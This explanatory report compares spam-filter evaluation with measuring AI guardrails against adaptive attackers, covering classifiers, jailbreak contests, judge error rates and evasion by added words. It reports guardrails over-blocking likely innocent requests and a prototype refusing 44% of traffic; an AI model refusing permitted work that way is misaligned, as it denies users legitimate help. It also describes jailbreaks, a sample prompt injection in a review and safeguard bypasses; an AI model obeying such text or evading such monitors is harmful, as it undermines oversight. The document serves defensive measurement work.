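# Measuring filter-based AI safeguards against adversaries who adapt

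## Spam filters and AI guardrails: the background

A filter scores each item passing through it and blocks those that score above a threshold. Email providers have used filters against spam, or unwanted bulk email, since the late 1990s. Since 2025, AI companies have also put filters around their leading models, mainly to keep people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. These newer filters are usually called guardrails. They screen what goes into or comes out of a model, and they are separate from the model's own training to refuse. When a filter blocks spammers or people trying to misuse an AI model, they can change what they send and try again. An attacker who does this is called an adaptive adversary, and it is hard to measure how well a filter works against one.

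### How a filter decides

A filter scores each item it receives, which may be an email, a request to an AI model or part of the model's answer. The score is higher the more the item resembles what the operator wants to keep out. Items that score below a threshold pass. Depending on how the operator has set it up, the filter either blocks items above the threshold or escalates them to a slower, more accurate check that makes the final decision.

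A filter does not have to discard what it blocks. A spam filter typically moves the message to a quarantine folder, where the recipient can still find it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that when a request trips the filters on Claude Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model instead.

The filter's operator also chooses the threshold. Lowering it reduces the miss rate (the share of harmful items that the filter lets through) but raises the false alarm rate (the share of harmless items that it blocks). For Fable 5, Anthropic accepted more false alarms than in any earlier launch. It set the filters to trigger on many cybersecurity requests that it knew were probably innocent, and called this over-blocking a "safety margin".

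### Inside a spam filter

SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, combines two of the main techniques. *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, by Cormack and Lynam, describes the early 2004 version. That version had a long list of handwritten rules, each with a pattern typical of spam and a fixed weight, and it added up the weights of the rules that a message matched. A second component learned from messages already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. It estimated how likely the new message was to be spam and converted the estimate into another weight, which could be negative, to add to the total. If the total exceeded 5.0, the filter classified the message as spam.

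In an invented example, a message matches three rules worth 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2 points, for a subtotal of 4.7. If its words resemble those of past spam, the learned component might add 1.9, and the message goes to quarantine with a total score of 6.6. If a colleague sends a message that matches the same rules but otherwise reads like the recipient's ordinary mail, the learned component might subtract 2.6, and the message passes with a score of 2.1.

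The learned component of a spam filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. If a word appears in one spam message out of ten but in only one legitimate message out of a thousand, finding it multiplies the odds of spam by a hundred. The simplest method, naive Bayes, multiplies the ratios for all the words in a message, as if each word occurred independently of the others. That assumption is false, but the method worked well enough to be useful. It also keeps learning, because each mistake the recipient reports changes the counts used to score later messages.

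A third technique, sender reputation, is based on where a message comes from. Operators share lists of network addresses known to send spam, and users keep lists of senders they trust. Reputation makes filters harder to test because the lists change constantly, and the same message may get a different score a week later. Cormack and Lynam dealt with this by assuming that the filters in their study used no outside source that varied over time.

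### Inside an AI guardrail

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented early guardrail, which was built at Anthropic. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, here harmful and harmless. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out which content is allowed and which is not. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. The researchers had a language model write large numbers of harmful and harmless requests and answers. They added versions that were translated, reworded or recast in the style of known attacks, then trained other language models on the result until they could tell the two kinds apart.

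The result was two classifiers. The input classifier scores the user's request before the model answers. The output classifier scores the answer as the model produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The output classifier works this way because users expect to see an answer as it appears, although scoring only the finished text would have been simpler.

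Each of these classifiers scores only one side of the conversation, which can be misleading. For example, whether the answer "yes" is harmful depends on the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which scores the answer as it is generated, together with the request that prompted it.

They also added a probe, a much cheaper device that works on the model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally on its way to each token. The probe takes a weighted sum of them and converts it into a probability of harm:

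p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are weights that the researchers fit to labelled examples, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. A running average over neighbouring tokens keeps a single odd value from blocking a whole answer.

In the final design, the probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic in a month-long trial, to a separate exchange classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. OpenAI built a similar two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its fast first classifier only checks whether the topic is sensitive, such as biology. OpenAI reports that it scans certain conversations with its 2026 model GPT-5.6 and blocks unsafe output in real time.

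### Guardrails and refusal training

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which is easy to confuse with filtering because the user may see a refusal in both cases. This training adjusts the model's own parameters, so the same system both judges the request and answers it. The training does not have to aim for flat refusals. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to an approach called safe-completions, which trains the model to be as helpful as the safety policy allows instead of classifying users' intentions as good or bad.

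The operator of a guardrail can retrain the filter, move its threshold or switch it off for particular customers without changing the model behind it, and Anthropic does all of these. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes exemptions for organisations the company has vetted. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), producing a new classifier after a reported attack takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes another hour or two, though putting it into service can take days.

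Sharma and colleagues tried to separate the contributions of refusal training and classifiers. They tested different set-ups on a sample of prompts from their red-teaming (authorised attempts to break the system in order to measure or improve it). A model with no safety training gave harmful detail in about 16% of cases. Refusal training reduced this only to about 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The comparison probably understates the effect of refusal training, because the red-teamers had often reworded their questions until they looked harmless. This would also explain why even the model with no safety training gave harmful detail so rarely.

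In practice, companies use both layers and others. In a July 2026 description of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic lists safety training, access controls and offline monitoring alongside the classifiers. Offline monitoring means reviewing conversations afterwards, when there is time for heavier analysis. It cannot stop an answer, but it can find attacks that the real-time filter missed.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

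A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, if a library's chatbot must never give away the ending of a novel, a reader who finds a phrasing that makes it name the murderer has jailbroken it. The jailbreak is narrow if the phrasing works only for that novel, and universal if it works for nearly every novel in the catalogue.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious harm usually takes many steps. A non-expert trying to build a weapon needs dozens of reliable answers, so a jailbreak that yields only one is not much use. Studies differ on how many requests a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal. Sharma and colleagues refer to "the vast majority" of queries in a domain, while Cunningham and colleagues refer to a majority, so counts of universal jailbreaks from different tests are not directly comparable.

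In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads. For example, a novelist might hide a line in an online review telling any AI model to recommend the novelist's own book. A library's chatbot that searches reviews for a recommendation could then give the user a rigged answer. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Not everyone distinguishes the two terms. Anthropic counted "prompt-injection attacks" among the methods that users tried in a public jailbreaking contest, where there was no third party to deceive.

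### From junk mail to Claude

Spam made up roughly a tenth of all email in 1998 and as much as four-fifths within a decade. Researchers at Microsoft began training filters on examples in 1997. Learned filters spread more widely after the programmer Paul Graham published his essay "A Plan for Spam" in 2002. Cormack and Lynam trace the statistical methods in the filters they tested to that essay. The person whose mail they studied also started filtering in 2002, after spam had passed 20% of his messages and he had overlooked two important ones among the spam. From 2005 the TREC Spam Track, part of a US government-supported series of evaluations, let research groups compare their filters on the same mail.

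Guardrails on leading AI models have a much shorter record than spam filters. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype of their classifiers, with bounties of up to $15,000. The task was to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of those invited, 183 took an active part, and the researchers estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype was far too strict for everyday use, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

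The researchers then built a more practical version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic reports that it cut the success rate of some 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The researchers had tested this version only against automated attacks, whereas the earlier, unusable version had withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people.

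In February 2025, a larger group of people tested the method in a public contest. Nobody got the guarded model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers because they got automatic feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic did not patch the classifiers during the week, which it could have done in normal service.

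In May 2025 Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind on Claude Opus 4, at first only against biological weapons, according to its launch announcement. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and within days US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had got past its cybersecurity safeguards. The government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users until July 1. The seriousness of the breach remains in dispute, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do.

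### The question of next month

Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which Anthropic reports blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. This result covers one filter against one technique at the end of June 2026. People deciding whether a model should be on the market need to know how the filter will perform in July and August, when attackers will have had time to look for other techniques.

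A filter may also change after it is tested. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. OpenAI says it runs automated red-teaming throughout a model's deployment and reproduces, mitigates and retests the jailbreaks people report. Even a planned release can differ from the system that was tested. The classifiers Anthropic deployed in 2025 were smaller than those in the public contest and were meant to raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic said there was "no guarantee" that they would be equally robust, and it expected jailbreakers to adapt to classifiers eventually.

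The value of a successful attack to the attacker also changes over time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. Just before then, such a jailbreak would have been serious. Every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate zero on the company's severity scale.

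A useful measurement therefore has to give some indication of how well a safeguard will work later, when the attacks, the filter and the stakes may all have changed. Spam researchers have worked on this problem for two decades longer than AI companies, using real mail in the order it arrived, from senders with a strong incentive to get past the filter.

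## Effectiveness at one moment: error rates, thresholds and uncertainty

To tell whether a filter is getting worse, its operator first has to know how well it works today. That takes two error rates, because a filter can fail in two ways, and an estimate of the uncertainty in each.

### Two kinds of error

Every item that reaches a filter ends up in one of four groups:

| | Harmful item | Harmless item |
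|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks it | Correct block | False alarm |
| Filter lets it pass | Miss | Correct pass |

The miss rate is a share of harmful items only and the false alarm rate is a share of harmless items only, so neither changes just because harmful items become rarer. Spam researchers report the same two rates under other names. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* defines them as the spam misclassification percentage (sm%) and the ham misclassification percentage (hm%), where "ham" means wanted mail.

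Spam filter vendors liked to advertise a single accuracy figure, the share of all messages that the filter handles correctly. *Measuring and marketing spam filter accuracy* (Graham-Cumming, 2005) shows why this figure is nearly useless. In its example, two filters each receive 7,000 spam messages and 3,000 legitimate ones. The first misses 70 spam messages and blocks 3 legitimate ones. The second catches all the spam but blocks 73 legitimate messages. Both are 99.27% accurate, but the second has a false alarm rate of 2.43%, against 0.1% for the first, so its users lose about one legitimate message in 40.

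Real filters show the same effect. In Cormack and Lynam's test, the filter CRM114 misclassified 1.41% of all messages and Bogofilter 5.43%, but CRM114 blocked 3.26% of the legitimate mail and Bogofilter only 0.08%. Most of the mail was spam, so the overall error rate mainly reflected missed spam. With AI guardrails, harmless exchanges probably outnumber harmful ones by far more than spam outnumbered legitimate mail in that test. If ten exchanges in ten million are harmful, a guardrail that blocks nothing is 99.9999% accurate.

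A single figure makes more sense if it includes how bad each error is. For an organisation whose mail is 65% spam, Graham-Cumming suggests:

cost = 0.65 × miss rate + 0.35 × H × false alarm rate

Here H is how many times worse it is to lose a legitimate message than to receive a spam message. On the published test results he used, CRM114's errors did less total harm than those of a filter called SpamProbe until H reached about 7. Above that, SpamProbe did less harm because it lost less good mail. The same calculation works for a guardrail, but a miss there might help someone build a weapon, and nobody has a defensible estimate of how many blocked homework questions would be as bad as that. Anthropic's over-blocking on Fable 5 implies a low value of H.

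### Moving the threshold

Both error rates depend on where the operator sets the threshold. Suppose a filter gives three harmful items scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four harmless items scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.6, it misses one of the three harmful items and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.35, it catches all three but blocks one of the four harmless items.

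A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful items a filter catches against its false alarm rate, for every possible threshold. If one filter's curve lies above another's everywhere, that filter is better at any false alarm rate. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept.

The area under the curve condenses all this into one number. Good spam filters score 0.999 or more out of 1, so the TREC researchers instead reported the area above the curve, as a percentage written (1-ROCA)%. This is the probability that a randomly chosen spam message gets a lower score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. The example with seven items has twelve pairs of one harmful and one harmless item. The filter scores one pair in the wrong order, giving the harmful item 0.4 and the harmless one 0.5, so the area above the curve is one-twelfth,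 or 8.3%.

TREC also reported the logistic average misclassification percentage, or lam%, which starts from the two error rates at the filter's actual threshold:

lam% = logit⁻¹( (logit(false alarm rate) + logit(miss rate)) / 2 ), where logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) )

The formula converts each error rate to odds, takes the geometric mean and converts the result back to a rate. For false alarms of 0.1% and misses of 2%, the odds are about 0.0010 and 0.0204. The square root of their product is 0.0045, so lam% is about 0.45%. An ordinary average would be 1.05%, and halving the false alarms would lower it only to 1.025%. Halving the odds of either error lowers lam% by the same amount.

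Cormack and Kołcz (2009) explain in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that moving the threshold tends to multiply the odds of one error by about as much as it divides the odds of the other, so lam% hardly changes. This makes lam% useful for measuring how well a filter separates the two kinds of item, rather than how strictly its operator sets the threshold. The drawback is that a filter with 2% false alarms and 0.1% misses also scores 0.45%, although its users would have a very different experience.

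A guardrail's operator has to pick one threshold, so the most useful figure is probably the miss rate at a stated false alarm rate. Cormack's reports give the miss rate at several false alarm rates. A miss rate reported without the false alarm rate can be badly misleading, as it would have been for Anthropic's 2025 prototype, which was robust but too strict to use.

### Why most flags can be wrong

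Suppose a guardrail flags 0.05% of 10 million exchanges, or 5,000, and only ten of the 10 million are harmful. At most ten flags are right and at least 4,990 are false alarms, so the precision, the share of flags that are right, is at most 0.2%. Precision is this low even though the guardrail wrongly flags only about 0.05% of harmless exchanges. For even half of its flags to be right, that false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

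The general formula, for a share h of harmful items, a miss rate m and a false alarm rate f, is:

precision = h(1 − m) / ( h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f )

Spam filters rarely have this problem because spam is common. If 8,000 of 10,000 messages are spam, a filter with 2% misses and 0.1% false alarms blocks 7,840 spam messages and 2 legitimate ones, for a precision of 99.97%. On the 10 million AI exchanges, a filter with the same error rates would flag about 10,000 harmless ones while catching nine or ten harmful ones.

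An operator therefore cannot estimate the number of attackers from the number of flags. The flag rate gives a good estimate of the false alarm rate, since nearly every flag is a false alarm. Ordinary traffic gives no comparable estimate of the miss rate, so somebody has to attack the guardrail on purpose to measure it. A reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges that the guardrail had passed would almost certainly find nothing harmful, whether the guardrail had missed one of the ten harmful exchanges or nine.

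### From attempts to attackers

A guardrail that blocks 99% of attempts does not stop 99% of attackers, because attackers can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Tries | Guardrail blocks 99% | Guardrail blocks 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

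How much a filter's miss rate matters depends on what the attacker wants. A spammer who sends a million messages through a filter that blocks 99% of them gets 10,000 delivered, and cares about that total. Someone who needs a single answer from an AI model cares only about the first success. Someone who needs thirty different answers would expect to make about 3,000 tries if each has a 1% chance of success.

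Real attempts are not independent, though, because some requests are easier to get through than others. In the extreme case, a guardrail blocks 99% of attempts because it always lets through one particular request in a hundred and always blocks the rest. An attacker who repeats one randomly chosen request a hundred times then succeeds with probability 1%, not the 63% expected if attempts were independent.

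Attack attempts also resemble each other. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, when they estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They assembled 1,500 candidate attacks from 67 known techniques, so many candidates shared techniques. They measured the overlap between each pair by dividing the number of techniques that both candidates used by the number that either used, leaving out any technique common to all candidates. They then discounted successes that overlapped. If n equally successful candidates all overlap by a share r, they count as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) distinct ones. For example, ten such candidates that overlap by half count as about 1.8.

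Both effects make 63% too high, as does the possibility that the operator notices the attempts and closes the account. But attackers also learn from their failures, so a person's hundredth try may be much better than the first, which would make 63% too low. Because the formula gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on a real attacker's success rate, an attack success rate should be reported with the number of tries allowed, and preferably measured at that number instead of calculated from single attempts.

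### What zero failures prove

Sometimes a test finds no successful attack at all. This does not show that the true success rate is zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If no attempts succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 0.3% after 1,000 attempts and about 14% after 20. Cormack and Lynam compute this bound exactly for spam filters.

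Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no universal jailbreak for either model. For the random attacks, the bound is again about 0.3%. However, they drew those attacks from more than 100 million possible combinations, so the result is compatible with 300,000 working jailbreaks in that pool (0.3% of 100 million). The 500 hand-picked attacks are useful extra evidence, but they don't tighten the bound because they aren't a random sample.

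The bound also applies only to attacks like those tried. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. The bound is also limited to the week of the test, in July 2026. In Microsoft's *The nuances of measuring spam effectiveness*, an engineer criticized studies of spam filters on the same grounds, because their results circulated for a very long time while the spam kept changing.

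### Who decides that an attack worked

These calculations assume that somebody knows which attacks succeeded. In a jailbreak test, the request is harmful by design, so testers must determine whether the answer gave the attacker anything useful. Experts are too slow and expensive to read thousands of answers, so most studies rely on a judge, a program that grades them. Like a filter, a judge has two error rates. The guardrail looks worse than it is if the judge counts failed attacks as successes, and better than it is if the judge misses real ones.

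The judge in the FAR.AI study gives each answer three scores: how fully it complies with the request, how relevant it is, and how much it contains of a prepared list of harmful details. An attack counts as successful only if all three scores reach their thresholds. To check the judge, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. They then looked again at the 84 answers on which judge and human disagreed, without knowing who had said what, and reversed 18 of the human labels. After that second look, the judge's error rates were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

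| Domain | Failed attacks counted as successes | Successes overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0 of 20: 0% (0–16.1) | 20 of 60: 33.3% (22.7–45.9) |
| Chemical | 5 of 66: 7.6% (3.3–16.5) | 8 of 42: 19.0% (10.0–33.3) |
| Cyber | 0 of 92: 0% (0–4.0) | 5 of 44: 11.4% (5.0–24.0) |
| Explosives | 1 of 85: 1.2% (0.2–6.4) | 14 of 52: 26.9% (16.8–40.3) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2 of 91: 2.2% (0.6–7.7) | 11 of 48: 22.9% (13.3–36.5) |
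| All | 8 of 354: 2.3% (1.1–4.4) | 58 of 246: 23.6% (18.7–29.3) |

This judge rarely marks a failure as a success, but it misses almost a quarter of real successes. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal only if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, so if the judge's errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count. The errors are not spread evenly, since the researchers found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, their counts are probably too low, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks.

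The table has other weaknesses. For the two models that were easy to jailbreak, the researchers sampled roughly equal numbers of answers that the judge had accepted and rejected. Of the 206 rejected answers, 58 were real successes. The judge rejects a larger share of answers in a full test, so it may miss more than 23.6% of the successes there. For the two more robust models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the researchers found no successful jailbreaks among the 200 sampled answers after re-examination, so the judge's miss rate on these models is unknown. The researchers also re-examined only the answers on which the judge and the human disagreed, so they did not correct errors that both had made.

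Other judges do worse, and they do not err in the same direction. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six of them on the same human-labelled answers. One set contained 330 answers, none of them an outright refusal, and 73 were successful jailbreaks. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but a judge that labelled every answer a failure would have agreed 78% of the time. Its precision was 64.7%. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge counted 85 successes, of which 55 were real, and missed another 18. Its total is close to the true 73 only because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out. The best judge, JADES, mistook only 3.9% of the failed attacks in this set for successes.

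The errors do not always cancel. The number of successes a judge counts equals the true number times its recall (the share of real successes it finds) divided by its precision. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges on 596 labelled answers. A classifier trained for the task had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it would overstate the number of successes by about 17%. Three general chat models used as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The worst of them would count less than a tenth of the real number of successes, making a guardrail tested with it look much more effective than it is. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the success rates from two newer judges differed by about 30% for two of the models tested.

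False successes accumulate over repeated attempts. FAR.AI's judge wrongly accepts 2.3% of failed attacks. If its errors are independent, a hundred failed tries at one request produce at least one false success about 90% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses thousands of human labels and finds that a popular attack, which makes up to 10,000 tries per request, owes much of its apparent success to the judge's mistakes. FAR.AI's 75% rule guards against this, since scattered false successes cannot add up to 75% of requests.

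*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, so a reported 60% with a precision of 0.7 would become 42%. This removes the false successes but does not add back the successes the judge missed. The study could not count those because its labellers saw only answers that one judge had already marked as harmful. That selection also left out most of the easy refusals, so the study's main finding, that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip, applies to hard cases and not to all answers.

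Even careful human labellers may use different criteria for harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an answer could count as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. FAR.AI required specific, usable detail, but its labellers were not experts in chemistry or biology and did not check whether the detail was correct. Success rates can therefore differ between studies even when the guardrails are the same.

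### How spam researchers checked their labels

Spam researchers had the same problem with the labels on their test mail. To build the 2005 TREC collection of 92,189 messages, the organisers ran several filters and had people decide the cases on which the filters disagreed. They rejected two shortcuts that tend to make filters look better than they are. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) explains that the absence of a user's complaint does not prove a message was classified correctly, and that deleting hard cases biases the result.

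The public then checked the organisers' labels through a website described in *SpamOrHam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), where visitors saw random messages from the collection and voted on whether each was spam. After 207,000 votes, the public agreed with the official labels on about 92% of the messages that had received a vote. Voters found some real errors, including a message to an alumni mailing list that the organisers had labelled as spam. But they also marked legitimate marketing from an airline as spam, and many mistook a fraudulent PayPal message for a real one.

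A widely repeated figure put human accuracy much higher, at 99.84%. jmason.ie's *The ‘humans are 99.84% accurate’ figure* (2004) traces it to one man who sorted 1,900 messages twice and found three mistakes, so it measures how consistent he was. Cormack and Kołcz compared two sets of votes from the website and found they disagreed on 10% of messages, which corresponds to an error rate of about 5% in each set.

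Errors of that size obscure the filter error rates the researchers wanted to measure. Cormack and Kołcz scored their best filter against three sets of labels for the same mail. Its error rate was 6.76% against the public's votes, 1.82% against the official labels and 0.85% against labels they made by combining the outputs of many filters. They argue that the last figure is closest to the truth, but concede that filters working from the same text might make the same mistakes.

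Comparing two filters was easier than measuring the error rates of one. Cormack and Kołcz set each filter's threshold so that its two error rates were equal. Then they looked only at messages on which two filters disagreed and counted how often each one matched the label. This works as long as the labels are right more often than chance. With one set of public votes as labels, some of them wrong, they could reliably tell the filters apart in 122 of 136 pairs, but the method does not give an error rate for either filter.

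The same approach could help with guardrails, provided the judge's mistakes do not favour one side. This condition is hard to meet, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that a judge's accuracy changes with both the model and the attack. Correct labels are also harder to establish for guardrails than for spam. Cormack and Kołcz could define spam as whatever most users would call spam, but a majority vote cannot establish whether instructions for making a nerve agent would work.

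## Adaptation: what spammers did when filters changed

A filter that misses 2% of spam in January may miss 10% in June, even if nobody has changed it. People usually explain this by saying that spammers have adapted, but they use "adapted" for three different processes.

Drift is change unrelated to the filter, as when sellers start advertising a new product. Abandonment happens across a whole population of senders. Once filters catch a trick, it stops being profitable, and the senders who use it switch to something else or give up. In search, one attacker looks for a way past one filter. Some spammers, for example, opened accounts at Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, and sent themselves test messages until they understood how to get past its filter, then started sending in bulk.

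Each process needs a different measurement. If the mail only drifts, an operator can retrain the filter on recent mail and measure the error rates again. If senders abandon tricks, the operator also needs to know how quickly a new rule becomes less effective. An attacker's search for a way past the filter is harder to anticipate, because the filter may do well on all the mail it receives until the attacker succeeds. Testers therefore have to attack the filter themselves.

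### Drift without an opponent

Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003) gives good examples of drift. Fawcett searched one archive's 2002 spam for words that appeared much more often in a particular week than their yearly average. Words such as "free" and "click" recurred all year. "Nigeria" and "Lagos" jumped in a single week, during a wave of messages asking for help moving money out of a Nigerian bank. "Christmas" rose towards the end of the year. In April 2003, sellers of playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men flooded inboxes. They soon stopped, and the words peculiar to that campaign then lost most of their value for recognising spam.

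Spam's share of mail also changes over time. Fawcett combined one person's spam with another's legitimate mail and found that spam's weekly share ranged from 67% to 99%. That range is only illustrative, since nobody received this mixture. In one real mailbox, though, spam's daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within a month.

Swings in the proportion of mail that is spam can look like adaptation. Suppose a filter misses 5% of spam and blocks 0.5% of legitimate mail. On a day when 32% of the mail is spam, it gets 1.94% of all messages wrong. On a day when 90% is spam, it gets 4.55% wrong. Anyone tracking only the overall error rate would think spammers had found a way through, although neither the miss rate nor the false alarm rate had changed.

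### A filter that expects a reply

A filter that keeps learning from recent mail can follow drift, or change in the mail over time. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that methods designed for drift do not account for changes that depend on the filter. They therefore modelled spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier gains from correct decisions and loses from errors. Adversary gains when a spam message gets through, but loses something with each change it makes to disguise the message.

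Classifier starts with naive Bayes. Taking logarithms turns its product of word ratios into a sum:

score(x) = ln( P(spam) / P(legitimate) ) + Σ ln( P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate) )

Here x is the message and each xᵢ is one of its features, such as whether it contains a certain word. Adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. In the experiments a delivered message was worth 20 units and each added word cost 1, so Adversary would add at most about 20 words.

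In an invented example, a message scores 3.0 above the threshold. Adding the word "syntax" would lower the score by 1.4, "workshop" by 1.0 and "abstract" by 0.8. All three words together would lower it by 3.2, enough to put the message below the threshold, at a cost of 3 units, so Adversary adds them.

Classifier can work out what Adversary will do. For each incoming message x′, it considers every spam message that Adversary would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

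P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x for which A(x) = x′

A(x) is the message that Adversary sends in place of x. A message that contains "syntax", "workshop" and "abstract" and scores just below the threshold now looks suspicious, because disguised spam would look the same.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. These are the results when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times worse than missing a spam message:

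| Filter and spam | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms substituted | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, synonyms substituted | 164 | 1 |

Adding words to spam raised the ordinary filter's miss rate from 20% to 100%, while a filter that anticipated the added words missed 19%. However, this adversary-aware filter knew the adversary's costs and gains exactly, which no real filter operator does, and it had the further advantage of an opponent who assumed it was not expecting an attack.

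The researchers also ran the game for several rounds in which Adversary could only add words. Adversary added innocent-looking words, the filter learned that those words now appeared in spam, and Adversary dropped them. Once the words had disappeared from spam, they looked innocent again, so Adversary went back to using them. The filter's performance never settled and instead alternated between two levels.

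Later work did not produce a general solution. *Adversarial classification* (2018) builds on this model and calls it pioneering, but says that equilibria in such general games are too complex to compute. Dritsoula and colleagues (2017) wrote that nobody had yet found the best classifier against an adaptive attacker with realistic aims. But the repeated game does predict that tricks should become rarer after filters learn them, and that some should return after filters forget them. Researchers can check this prediction against old mail.

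### Six filters and twelve years of spam

The longest public record for such a check is Guenter's *SPAM Archive*. Since early 1998, Bruce Guenter has planted bait addresses where spammers' address-collecting programs will find them, and has kept everything that arrives. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six releases of SpamAssassin on 2,223,353 messages from this archive, dated from 1998 to February 2010. They date the releases from 2002 to 2009. They switched off all rules that depended on outside information, such as lists of bad senders, because some old copies of those lists no longer existed.

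SpamAssassin's 2002 release had 655 rules. By the 2003 release, its developers had deleted 347 of them and added 283 new ones, and each later release dropped another 122 to 315.

To see how well new rules lasted, the researchers computed how many of the rules introduced in each release an average spam message matched in each period. For five of the six releases, this number fell after the release date, most slowly for the rules from 2002. The exception was release 3.3.0, and the researchers suspected that spammers had not yet had time to react. They are very likely right, because although they dated the release to June 2009, the Apache Software Foundation (2010) announced it on January 26, 2010, about a month before the end of their data.

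For each message, they also identified the release with the most matching rules. Release 3.2.0 was the best detector for more than 65% of 2006 spam but less than 30% of 2007 spam. Every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out.

Old kinds of spam never disappeared, though. In early 2010, the newest release was the best detector for 60% of messages, release 3.2.0 for more than 15%, and even older releases for the rest. Guerra and colleagues think that some senders relied on old bulk-mailing software or still believed old tricks worked. They noticed that the share of spam best detected by release 3.2.0 had risen again in 2010, and suggested that spammers were returning to a tactic the newer release handled less well. The repeated game predicts this cycle, but two months of 2010 data are weak evidence for it.

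Finally, the researchers grouped the messages by which releases would have blocked them at the standard threshold of 5.0. About 41% were in a group that every release mostly caught, 11% in a group that every release mostly missed, and 12% in a group that only the newest release caught reliably.

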